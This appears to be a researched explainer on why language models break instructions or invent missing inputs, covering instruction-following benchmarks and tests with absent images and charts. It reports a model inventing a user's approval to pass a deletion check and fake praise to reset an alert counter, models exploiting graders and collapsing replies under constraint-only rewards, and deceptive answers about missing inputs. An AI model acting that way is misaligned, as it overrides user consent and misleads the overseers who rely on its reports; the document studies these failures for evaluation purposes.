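# When language models ignore instructions or invent missing inputs: causes, shortcuts and grading

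## What does it mean to ignore an instruction or assume text that is not there?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text, called the prompt, and write text in reply. Their replies sometimes fail to match the prompt, and two kinds of mismatch are easy to confuse. An instruction violation is an output that breaks a requirement in the prompt, such as a length limit, a format or a prohibition. An input hallucination is an output that invents or misreports something the prompt was supposed to contain, such as a file, an image, an earlier message or the result of a tool like a web search.

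One short prompt can produce both errors. Suppose a user types "Summarise the attached report in exactly five bullet points" but attaches nothing, because the upload failed or the user forgot. The model might reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | Five bullets? | Invents a report? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five bullets on the report's supposed findings | Yes | Yes | Input hallucination |
| Seven bullets on the report's supposed findings | No | Yes | Input hallucination and instruction violation |
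| A plain sentence saying that nothing is attached | No | No | None, on a sensible reading of the prompt |
| Five bullets, each saying that the report is missing | Yes | No | None |

Cutting two bullets from the seven-bullet reply would fix the instruction violation, but the remaining five would still describe a report that nobody sent. The shorter reply may even do more harm, because its format looks correct. "Bullet points" and "exactly five" are constraints, meaning separately checkable requirements within an instruction, while the words "the attached report" presuppose that a report exists.

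Abstention means saying that a question cannot be answered or that something needed is missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test that includes prompts of this sort, with attachments that the user names but does not attach, unfilled template slots and references to earlier conversations that never took place. Anthropic counts asking for the missing piece as the honest response. The plain sentence comes close to that, but it contains no bullets, so a program that only counts bullets would mark it as an instruction violation. Most people would read the prompt more generously and apply "exactly five" only to the summary, which cannot be written without the report. The five bullets that each mention the absence would pass the bullet count, but they all repeat the same point.

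A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world rather than about the prompt. An invented bullet such as "World population fell in 2022" is false about both the world and the report. The bullet "World population passed eight billion in 2022" is true, but it is still an input hallucination because the reply presents it as a finding of a report that does not exist. Checking the bullets against an encyclopedia would therefore not show whether the model had read anything.

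*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which the source document exists. A news article reports that TechCorp's quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, below analysts' forecast of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that TechCorp beat expectations. To classify this as a hallucination, the paper specifies a reference world (the facts in the article), a view (how much of that world the model can see) and a policy for conflicts, under which the article overrides any outside knowledge. A summary that contradicted the article would therefore count as a hallucination even if the journalist had got the figures wrong. In the case of the missing report, the view is empty, so the model has no basis for any claim about the report's content, even if the claim happens to be correct.

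### A wrong detail and a false premise

The TechCorp summary and the five invented bullets are both input hallucinations, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distinguish them in *Mirage*. They asked models questions about images without supplying any, and the models often described the missing images in detail. The paper defines the mirage effect as an answer that describes non-existent visual input without expressing any uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption or a hypothetical scenario. It uses "hallucination" for cases where a model fills in ungrounded details "within a valid epistemic frame", which is roughly what the model takes for granted about the information in front of it. A model that garbles TechCorp's results has misreported one line of an article that does exist. But a model that describes a fracture in an X-ray nobody uploaded has adopted a false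 premise about the whole conversation, and everything it says afterwards depends on that premise.

A reader who doubts the TechCorp summary can reopen the article and correct the line. The five findings from the missing report can't be corrected this way, because there is no report to check them against. If the user next asks which finding is most urgent, an answer consistent with the earlier bullets only adds to the invention. Asadi and colleagues also point out that a mirage answer can be correct. Asked whether an absent X-ray shows a fracture, a model may answer yes, and the answer key may agree. A grader who looks only for false or inconsistent statements will then find nothing wrong. An openly labelled guess falls outside the definition. A reply that begins "No report came through, but reports of this type usually cover the following" makes clear that the report is missing, whether or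 not the rest is useful.

The distinction is not always sharp. Suppose a model receives ten pages of a twelve-page report and summarises the conclusion, which is on the missing page twelve. The model is right that there is a report but wrong that it received the conclusion, so the error fits either category. This is a reason to treat the mirage as the image form of input hallucination, although Asadi and colleagues contrast mirages with hallucinations.

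Nobody has settled the vocabulary, and the same reply can land under quite different headings:

- Anthropic, in the Opus 4.8 card, separates factual hallucinations from situational ones, which are errors about the model's own situation, such as responding to an attachment that nobody provided. It treats factual hallucination as a problem of knowledge calibration (how well a model's confidence tracks what it knows) and situational hallucination as a problem of self-awareness.
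- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three months later, has a measure named "input hallucination". It covers inventing or materially misrepresenting files, tool outputs or past user turns, so it takes in TechCorp and the missing report alike. A closing line such as "I have checked these points against the report" would also fall under a separate measure, false completion claims.
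- OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) discusses questions about missing images under deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.
- *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, has a category for outputs that miss a requirement on length, format, tone or wording. It lists this as a type of hallucination, alongside contradicting the input.

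Anyone who compares "hallucination" figures from two such sources without reading the definitions may be comparing miscounted bullets with invented reports.

### What a prompt contains

A model receives more than the user's typed request. A system message usually comes first and holds standing instructions from whoever runs the product, which is how Anthropic (2026) describes the system prompt of its chat service on its Transparency Hub. A developer who builds an application on a model may add a developer message. The user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any files and tool results follow. In a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) listed the roles platform, developer (formerly "system"), user, assistant and tool. It described the user role as a place for input from end users but also as a catch-all for data that the model needs, so a request and the document it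 concerns can arrive under the same label.

A text document typically reaches the model as part of the prompt. For example, Anthropic's developer guide *Reduce hallucinations* includes a sample prompt that asks for an analysis of a report on a company acquisition, with a pair of tags marking where the report's text goes. Software inserts the text before the model receives the prompt. If the software fails, the model may receive the request and the tags with either nothing or only the placeholder's name between them. Unless someone has programmed a warning, the model gets no error message and has to infer that the report is missing.

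Several parties write into one prompt, so their instructions can conflict. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply. In the GPT-5 card, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Only a binding instruction can be violated, so if the system message forbids bullet points, a model that answers our user in prose has obeyed. Text inside a file or a web page has even less authority. OpenAI teaches its models to ignore instructions that attackers plant in such content, so a report containing the words "write seven bullets instead" would not excuse seven bullets. Anthropic's measure of ignored constraints is similarly limited to appropriate constraints that the operator or the user explicitly states in the prompt.

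### Training and graders

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which makes it good at continuing text plausibly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant.

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. For example, OpenAI says it used this method to make GPT-5 less sycophantic, that is, less prone to flatter users and agree with them. The company scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use for sycophancy, then used the scores as a reward signal.

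The grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, produces the score. It may work during training or in an evaluation, where the score informs the developers but is not used to train the model. A program can count bullets, while a person or a model can apply a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "covers the main findings" and "uses plain language". In its tests of factual recall, Anthropic has each response graded as correct, incorrect or an acknowledgement that the model could not answer. A bullet counter has no category for abstention, so it would give full marks to the five invented bullets and none to the plain sentence. A person applying the rubric without knowing that the upload had failed might well do the same.

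Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this through reinforcement learning, and reports that they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Researchers can read the chain of thought, but it is an unreliable record of what the model used to reach its answer. Asadi and colleagues found reasoning text that discussed the visual features of an absent image as if the image were there.

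### The error, its cause and the pursuit of credit

Three questions about the five invented bullets are easily confused: what the output got wrong, what caused the error, and whether the model was trying to get credit. Anyone who can see the prompt and the reply can answer the first, because the reply describes a report that the prompt does not contain.

The reply alone does not reveal the cause, which lies in the model's training and internal workings. Pretraining may have taught the model to continue a request for a summary with a summary. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened that tendency if graders preferred answers that looked complete. OpenAI allows for both routes when it discusses deception. It says models may pick up some deception from deceptive text in the pretraining data and may learn some during reinforcement learning, where an attempt that tricks a fallible grader earns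 a high reward.

Even if we fully understood what caused a model to ignore an instruction or invent text, we still might not know whether it was pursuing credit. A shortcut is a way of getting credit for a task without doing it, and it is strategic if the model takes it because it expects the credit. If graders rewarded invented summaries during training, the model could develop a habit of inventing them without any expectation about graders. A model can also think about a grader without gaming it. Anthropic monitors training for what it calls grader awareness, which is reasoning about a grader or reward that will judge the work, in tasks whose prompts do not describe any grading. It reports that this reasoning sometimes leads to exploiting the grader, but it does not think that happens in most of the cases it flags.

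Two incidents from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Fable 5.1 inside the company were input hallucinations, because in both the model invented a user's message. In the first, the model was counting consecutive alerts that drew no human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. In the second, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion that would free computing power for an experiment, and the model satisfied the check with a quotation the user had never written. The invented praise had no obvious use, but the invented approval removed an obstacle to the task and so may look purposeful. That purpose could be finishing the user's job or earning a grader's credit, and distinguishing the two requires tests that vary what the model stands to gain.

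## How often do models break explicit instructions, and why?

Current language models usually follow a single plain instruction, but they often break at least one item on a long list. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) report in *SEIF* that Claude Opus 4.7 met every constraint in 89% of prompts on a test of short instructions. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that the same model scored 34% on a test of long instructions. The second test's prompts were harder, and each also gave the model many more chances to fail.

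### How a program checks a constraint

The short test was IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method) that Zhou, Lu and colleagues published in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden word, an answer in capital letters or an exact number of bullet points (the constraint in the missing-report example). Zhou and colleagues added one to three constraints to each base request, such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked every prompt by hand.

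An example prompt in the UK AI Security Institute's *IFEval* documentation forbids commas, requires at least three highlighted sections and sets a word count. IFEval's program checks the reply for commas, counts the passages highlighted with asterisks, and counts the words. Each check returns true or false, and rerunning it on the same reply gives the same result.

A check this literal can fail a reply that any reader would accept. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", it may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark the bold break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report two scores. For the strict score, the program tests the reply exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, it also tries three edits: removing the bold and italic markers, deleting the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line. It tests all eight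 combinations of these edits, including the unedited reply, and the constraint passes if any version passes. This lets some real violations through. For example, a 110-word reply passes a 100-word limit if its last line has 15 words.

Scores also depend on the unit of counting. A per-constraint score is the share of all constraints that the model met, while a per-prompt score is the share of prompts in which it met every one. Zhou and colleagues gave both for two models of 2023:

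| Model | Per constraint, strict | Per constraint, loose | Per prompt, strict | Per prompt, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| PaLM 2 S | 55.8% | 59.1% | 43.1% | 47.0% |

Loose checking raises these scores by two to four points. Scoring by prompt instead of by constraint lowers GPT-4's score by about seven points and that of the weaker PaLM 2 S by about thirteen. The names of these scores are easy to confuse because Zhou and colleagues call the per-constraint score "instruction-level", while *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses "instruction-level accuracy" for meeting every constraint in the prompt.

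IFEval no longer separates strong models well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many models score above 80%, including some with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). A high score is also weak evidence that the answers are good. As Mehta and colleagues point out, a model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and whatever letter the prompt forbids.

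### How small error rates accumulate

Each constraint in a prompt is scored 1 if the model met it and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues define the per-constraint score as the average of these numbers and the whole-prompt score as their product, so one missed constraint makes the whole-prompt score 0.

Suppose a model meets each constraint independently with probability p. Its expected per-constraint score is p however long the list is, but its chance of meeting all n constraints is pⁿ. If it meets each constraint 95% of the time, it would satisfy all the constraints in a ten-constraint prompt about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). With twenty constraints, that falls to 36%, and with forty, to 13%. To satisfy ten constraints together 95% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99.5% of the time.

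A company that adds ten rules to a ten-rule system prompt should expect many more replies that break at least one rule, even if the model follows each rule as reliably as before.

The assumption that a model follows each constraint independently roughly holds on IFEval. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an IFEval prompt contains 1.5 constraints on average. Raising GPT-4's strict per-constraint score of 0.836 to the power 1.5 gives 0.76, very close to the 0.769 that Zhou and colleagues measured for whole prompts. The assumption does not hold on longer prompts.

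### Unfamiliar constraints

A high IFEval score could mean that a model follows instructions well in general, or only that it has been trained on these 25 constraint types. To distinguish between these explanations, Pyatkin and colleagues built a second benchmark, IFBench. They wrote 58 new constraint types that a program can also check, and added them to 300 requests from real chatbot conversations. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

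*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) reports the same gap in two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B satisfied 71.2% of prompts on a subset of IFEval and 26.5% on IFBench, while Llama-3.1-8B satisfied 80.6% and 22.5%.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its particular constraints better than the general skill. Developers were able to train models on those constraints, and the technical report on one model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes making practice data from IFEval's own list of constraint types. But the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose IFBench's constraints partly for their difficulty. A model with no special practice on either set might do worse on IFBench too.

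Their training experiments are more convincing, because they changed the training data and measured the result. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards from the checking programs, on about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. In one series of runs, they started with 29 new training constraints, none of which appears in either benchmark, and added between 5 and 25 of the IFEval types. Training on the full set of IFEval types gave the best IFEval scores but made less difference on IFBench. In another series, they trained a model on constraints whose numbers lay outside the test's range, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's range worked about as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

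These runs show that training on a narrow range of constraints can make a model good mainly at constraints like those, at least in Tülu 3, the eight-billion-parameter model used for most of the runs. More varied training helped a good deal. The final version of the training raised Tülu 3's IFEval score from 82.4 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 28.9 to about 45 (45.9 in the paper's text, 44.6 in its tables), though the model still failed more than half of IFBench. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with up to three, even though neither benchmark puts more than three in a prompt.

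The model also did worse on AlpacaEval 2, a test of the general quality of chat answers, where its score fell from 33.5 before constraint training to 21.3 after it. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict between obeying a constraint and answering well with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a usable recipe but repeat words, while models that have had constraint training tend to obey the rule but write a worse recipe.

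In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the practice set that Pyatkin and colleagues had released, with a reward based only on whether the reply met the constraints, not on whether it answered the question. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, but the median reply had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38% of replies scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. Some replies consisted of little more than the required tokens, others of empty section headings or one repeated phrase.

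When the team trained the same model on their own data, where most of the reward depends on covering the requested content, replies stayed between about 390 and 530 words. This data differs from IFTrain in topics and format as well as reward, but a version that imitated IFTrain's prompt format also avoided the collapse, so the reward is the more likely explanation.

Zhang and colleagues point out that when a model's reward is averaged across constraints, a reply that exceeds the length limit can earn the same reward as one with the wrong tone, so the model learns nothing about which requirement it missed. They argue that this could lead a model to neglect some constraints altogether. The alternative, rewarding only replies that meet every constraint, gives a weak model almost nothing to learn from.

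### Long and realistic instructions

IFEval's prompts are much shorter than the instructions that companies write for agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools. Qi and colleagues built AgentIF from the system prompts of 50 agent applications, 40 from public code repositories and ten from industrial systems. They paired each prompt with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words.

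Models from 2024 and early 2025 did poorly. o1-mini met the most constraints, at 59.8%, and QwQ-32B followed the most instructions in full, at 27.2%. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the constraints, although it scores 87.0 on IFEval.

These figures also show that failures can be far from independent. If o1-mini met each of 11.9 constraints independently 59.8% of the time, it would fully satisfy about 0.2% of instructions, but it satisfied 26.9%. Its failures must be concentrated in some instructions, while others have few or easy constraints that it meets together. A developer therefore can't use a per-constraint average to work out how many replies will be entirely correct.

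Ren and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, meets 66.1% of AgentIF's constraints, against 58.5% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is identical to the one Qi and colleagues published a year earlier, so it may come from their run, and small differences in set-up could account for part of the gap. Even if the whole gap is real, an improvement of under eight points is modest for two models about two years apart.

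AdvancedIF has more than 1,600 prompts, which experts paired with rubrics. Mehta and colleagues report that the most capable models of the time scored only about 75% on it.

Mehta and his co-authors at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, built their own, more demanding benchmark, ComplexConstraints. Its 75 public prompts imitate professional work such as scheduling and business writing. Each has between 10 and 40 criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets all of them. Some constraints depend on one another or apply only under certain conditions, and some are unstated. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 4.9%.

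GPT-5.4 passed 4.9% of prompts and GPT-5.5 passed 38.7%, but the gap looks smaller per criterion. The prompts average 20.8 criteria, and a response must meet all of them to pass. If failures were independent, GPT-5.4 would be meeting each criterion about 86% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 96%. The actual per-criterion rates may be lower, since failures cluster. The pass rates also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the prompts' difficulty was tuned against a frontier model.

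Later scores are much higher. An undated leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 73.7% on ComplexConstraints and GPT-6 Astra at 70.8%. If a reply must still meet every criterion to pass, then on the same assumption the best model meets each one about 98.5% of the time. Reducing the error rate per criterion from roughly 4% to 1.5% would nearly double the share of flawless replies.

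Models still find instructions in very long documents harder to follow. Surge AI also tests whether agents can carry out office tasks while following a 100-page company handbook, and the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%.

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models on LIFT-Bench, in which the model drafts a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to one section, such as "this section should be in German". The other tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole response. Each score is the average share of constraints met, with a small weight for following the outline.

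| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Most of these models follow rules almost perfectly when each rule applies to its own part of the document. They do worse when rules apply to the whole response, even though those prompts contain far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models still scored significantly lower on the whole-response tasks.

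Layout may explain part of the drop on the whole-response prompts, because they state their constraints in running prose, while the section prompts list them as bullets under headings. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that models struggle to follow a rule throughout a long answer. Oddly, the small GPT-5 nano matches GPT-5.5 on the whole-response tasks.

The section scores are probably a little too high. A language model judged the constraints that a program couldn't check, and it accepted 45 of the 78 replies that human annotators rejected. It was even more lenient when judging whole documents than single sections, so its errors are unlikely to explain the low scores in the right-hand column.

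### Does each added constraint make the others harder?

As a list of constraints grows, more replies will break at least one of them, even if the model follows each constraint as reliably as before. A longer list might also make the model worse at following each constraint, which would lower the per-constraint score.

In AgentIF, success rates fall as instructions get longer and as they contain more constraints, and the models follow almost none of the instructions over 6,000 words perfectly. This is only a correlation, because Qi and colleagues sorted existing instructions by length, and the long ones may also involve harder tasks or more complicated tools.

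*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) varied the number of instructions directly. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes a list of up to 500 specified keywords. With 500 keywords, the best models of mid-2025 included 68% of them. Because the task stayed the same while the list grew, the design shows that adding instructions causes models to miss more of them, though only for one simple type of constraint and at a length few users would reach.

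LIFT-Bench tests current models with more varied constraints. Goldstein and colleagues kept the topics and outlines fixed and changed only the number of constraints, in four steps from "few" to "numerous". On the shorter documents, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 and GPT-5 nano's from 0.71 to 0.47. The team then looked at sections whose own number of constraints had not changed, to see whether rules elsewhere in the document affected them. Each step lowered scores on these sections by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5, 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

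Extra constraints interfere with one another, and the effect is large in small models. The strongest models of 2026 show almost none of it in prompts with up to 80 constraints. Their low whole-prompt scores on benchmarks like ComplexConstraints come more from the chances of failure adding up across constraints, and from some criteria being hard, than from a longer list making each constraint harder to follow.

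### Conditions and conflicts

Some rules apply only under certain conditions, for example "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword". On AgentIF, models met these conditional constraints between 24% and 42% of the time, while most models met plain constraints more than half the time. A model can fail by misjudging whether the condition applies, or by recognizing that it applies and still ignoring the rule.

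To separate mistakes about a condition from failures to follow the instruction itself, Qi and colleagues took conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the condition so that the rule always applied, and ran the models again. The models then obeyed in more than 30% of cases, and the team attributes those original failures to mistakes about the condition. Because the test changes the prompt, it provides better evidence than a correlation. But the team retested only failures, some of which would become successes after any change of wording. A comparison with reworded unconditional constraints would have shown how many. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

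Models also struggle to follow rules about tool use. Success rates on these rules ranged from about 40% to 46%. In a sample of 50 errors from each of four models, the most common were using a forbidden tool and leaving out a required one.

Other failures come from conflicting instructions. A system message is supposed to outrank a user message, but *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) found that six leading models did not reliably follow that ranking when the two messages contained incompatible formatting demands. The models often favoured a certain type of constraint whichever message it was in, and appeals to authority or expertise in the wording influenced them more than the message's rank. Because the study controlled which demand went in which message, the result shows that rank had little effect on these models. The models date from early 2025, and developers have since been training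 models to follow the hierarchy.

AgentIF reports a related weakness in models, though the evidence is less certain. About a quarter of its instructions contain a rule about other rules, such as one specifying which of several constraints to apply. Models generally did worst on rules that required them to select one constraint and ignore the rest. Qi and colleagues suggest that the conflict with the original constraints confuses the model, but they compared different kinds of instruction and did not test that explanation.

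### Instructions spread over several turns

Users often reveal what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete prompts into pieces and supplied one piece per turn. Performance fell by 39% on average, mostly because models became less reliable. The same model might succeed in one run of a conversation and fail badly in the next. Laban and colleagues saw models make assumptions early, attempt a full answer too soon and then stick to it.

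Performance stayed close to normal when the researchers supplied all the pieces in a single message, so most of the harm came from spreading the pieces over several turns rather than from the cutting itself. This is good causal evidence, but the scores measure success at whole tasks such as writing code, which models can fail for reasons other than dropping a constraint.

The evidence for newer models is indirect. Ren and colleagues report a score of 78.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 on Multi-IF, which extends IFEval-style constraints over several turns and languages, compared with 71.1 for GPT-4o. Opus 4.7 scores 89.1 on IFEval. The gap of about eleven points suggests that conversations are still harder for it, but the extra languages could also be responsible.

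### Does longer reasoning draw models away from the instructions?

A model that writes a long chain of thought puts hundreds or thousands of words between the instruction and its answer. In *When Thinking Fails* (2025), Xiaomin Li and colleagues tested 15 models with and without step-by-step reasoning on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a benchmark of more complicated constraints. Reasoning lowered the scores. It sometimes helped with formatting or exact wording, but models also overlooked simple constraints or added content that broke them. For example, an explanation before a required one-word answer would break the constraint.

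Because each model was compared with itself, reasoning is a likely cause of the drop. The researchers' explanation of how reasoning causes it has less support. They measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each part of the text when it produces the next word, and found that attention to the constraint's words was lower after reasoning. This is a correlation, so something else could cause both the lower attention and the violation.

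In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu and colleagues (2025) added constraints to mathematics problems. Models with more training in long reasoning often followed the constraints less well, especially when their responses were long. The comparison is partly between different models, which also differ in many other ways. Simple interventions partly restored compliance but reduced mathematical accuracy to some extent.

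On AgentIF, by contrast, Qi and colleagues report that reasoning models generally did better, though by small margins. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, met 57.9% of the constraints, compared with 56.7% for V3, and also did slightly better on formatting. However, the reasoning models left out required tools more often. Qi and colleagues guess that the models relied on their own knowledge instead, but nobody has tested this.

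Models can overcome whatever harm reasoning did to instruction following in 2025. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both reason before answering, and both score at least 0.95 on LIFT-Bench's section tasks. LIFT-Bench's published scores don't show whether reasoning still lowers their scores, because they don't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

### Signals inside the model

The experiments so far change the prompt or the training and observe the reply. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo and colleagues (2024) instead studied the long lists of numbers that several small open models use to represent text internally. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers and found a direction (a weighted combination of them) that predicted, before the model had written anything, whether the reply would comply.

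The team also shifted the model's internal numbers along that direction as it worked. Compliance rose more than it did after random shifts of the same kind, and the quality of the replies did not fall. The direction therefore has some causal influence on whether the model follows instructions, in addition to predicting it.

The classifier worked on new tasks with familiar constraints but failed on types of constraint it had not seen, so the signal isn't a general measure of instruction-following. The IFBench results show a similar limit. The direction was also more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the instruction was. In those models, at least, some violations depended on wording, and the same request phrased differently might have succeeded. Whether the much larger models of 2026 contain a similar signal is unknown.

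## How often do models answer about an input they never received?

Language models invent missing inputs at rates from under 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the model, what is missing and the wording of the prompt. In each test behind these figures, researchers take a task that needs an input, such as a question about a chart, remove the input without telling the model, and count the replies that treat it as present.

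Every prompt in such a test lacks its input, so the result measures how often a model invents an input when one is missing. Users see inventions far less often, because most inputs arrive. If one image upload in a thousand failed and the model invented an answer in 60% of those cases, users would get six invented answers for every 10,000 questions about images. Those six could still do harm, since they would look like the other answers.

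A model that responded to every prompt by saying the image was missing would get a perfect score on these tests but be useless. A low invention rate is therefore a good result only if the model still answers when it does receive the input.

### Missing charts and broken tools

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3, an earlier reasoning model. In one test, the models answered questions about charts from the CharXiv dataset with all the images removed. In another, they had to research questions on the web with broken browsing tools. In a third, they were given programming tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, such as no network access. OpenAI measured the share of responses it classified as deceptive. When a chart is missing, a deceptive response will usually be one that answers as if the model had seen the chart.

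| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions, images removed | 87% | 9% |
| Web research, broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming, impossible obstacle | 47% | 17% |

The failure rate fell to about a tenth of o3's on missing charts, but only to about a third of o3's on programming.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks much like these. It removed important content from user requests, disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. The low rates show that this training worked on similar cases, but they are weaker evidence that the model learned to notice missing information in general.

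A broader test in the same card, AbstentionBench, suggests that gpt-5-thinking did not fully learn this. The test contains questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, and o3 on 44%. Many of these questions are harder to recognise as unanswerable than a question about a missing chart, so the two results don't contradict each other.

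### Two hundred questions about absent images

Asadi and colleagues built a test called Phantom-0 from 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. Subjects include chest X-rays, tissue slides, birds, number plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. The researchers sent each question without an image or further instructions, except that if a question also made sense without an image, such as what phase the moon is in, they added the sentence "Answer based on the image."

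The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, some both with and without extended reasoning. On average across the categories, they confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did worse than older ones.

The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to name the object in a missing astronomy picture, it answered Mars, while GPT-4.1 answered Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the Moon. GPT-5 identified a missing tissue slide as kidney, and Sonnet 4.5 as heart muscle. If the models had been recalling a familiar picture from their training data, they would probably have agreed more often.

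Asadi and colleagues then repeated the test with a type of instruction common in evaluations of image models. It told the model that it was a helpful vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. Such instructions are meant to keep a model's answers close to the image, but this one implied that there was an image to look at, and most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%.

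The models also noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat products than through the API, the interface other software uses to send prompts to a model. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the chat products have extra safeguards. The chat products' advantage disappeared when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt. An application could easily create the same situation by recording that a user attached a file and then losing the file before the model receives it.

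#### What Phantom-0 counts as a mirage

GPT-5 graded the Phantom-0 responses by checking whether each one mentioned that the image was missing or expressed any uncertainty. Every response that did neither counted as a mirage. The paper's definition is narrower because it also requires the response to describe visual content.

The difference can raise or lower the rate. If a model describes a hairline fracture in an absent X-ray but adds that it can't be certain, the grader should count the response as uncertainty and not as a mirage, even though it reports an invented fracture. A confident answer drawn from general knowledge would count as a mirage even if it described no image. The added sentence about basing the answer on the image should make this second kind of error rare.

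The sample is also small. If we treat the 200 questions as a random sample, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. For a single category of ten questions, the margin is about 30 points. Phantom-0 is good evidence that the behaviour was common in the models of late 2025, but weak evidence about which model was worst or which subjects were most affected.

### Why GPT-5 does well on one test and badly on the other

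OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking failed on 9% of questions about missing charts, while Asadi and colleagues include GPT-5 among the models that describe missing images most of the time. Both results can be right because the tests differ in several ways.

CharXiv covers only charts, while Phantom-0 covers 20 kinds of image. Questions about charts often ask for a particular label or value, so a model may find a missing chart harder to ignore than a missing bird photograph, for which a common species is a plausible answer. This is a guess, but it would fit with OpenAI's training, which directly rewarded the model for admitting that an input was missing. A model could learn to admit this for the kinds of request it practised on and still describe a painting it never received.

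The model settings differed too. OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version, while Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning switched off.

OpenAI's definition of failure probably explains little of the gap. OpenAI looked for responses that misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions. Under a strict reading, an answer about a missing chart might pass if the model's reasoning also treated the chart as present, because the answer would match the reasoning. But o3's rate of 87% suggests that OpenAI's classifier did catch most invented charts.

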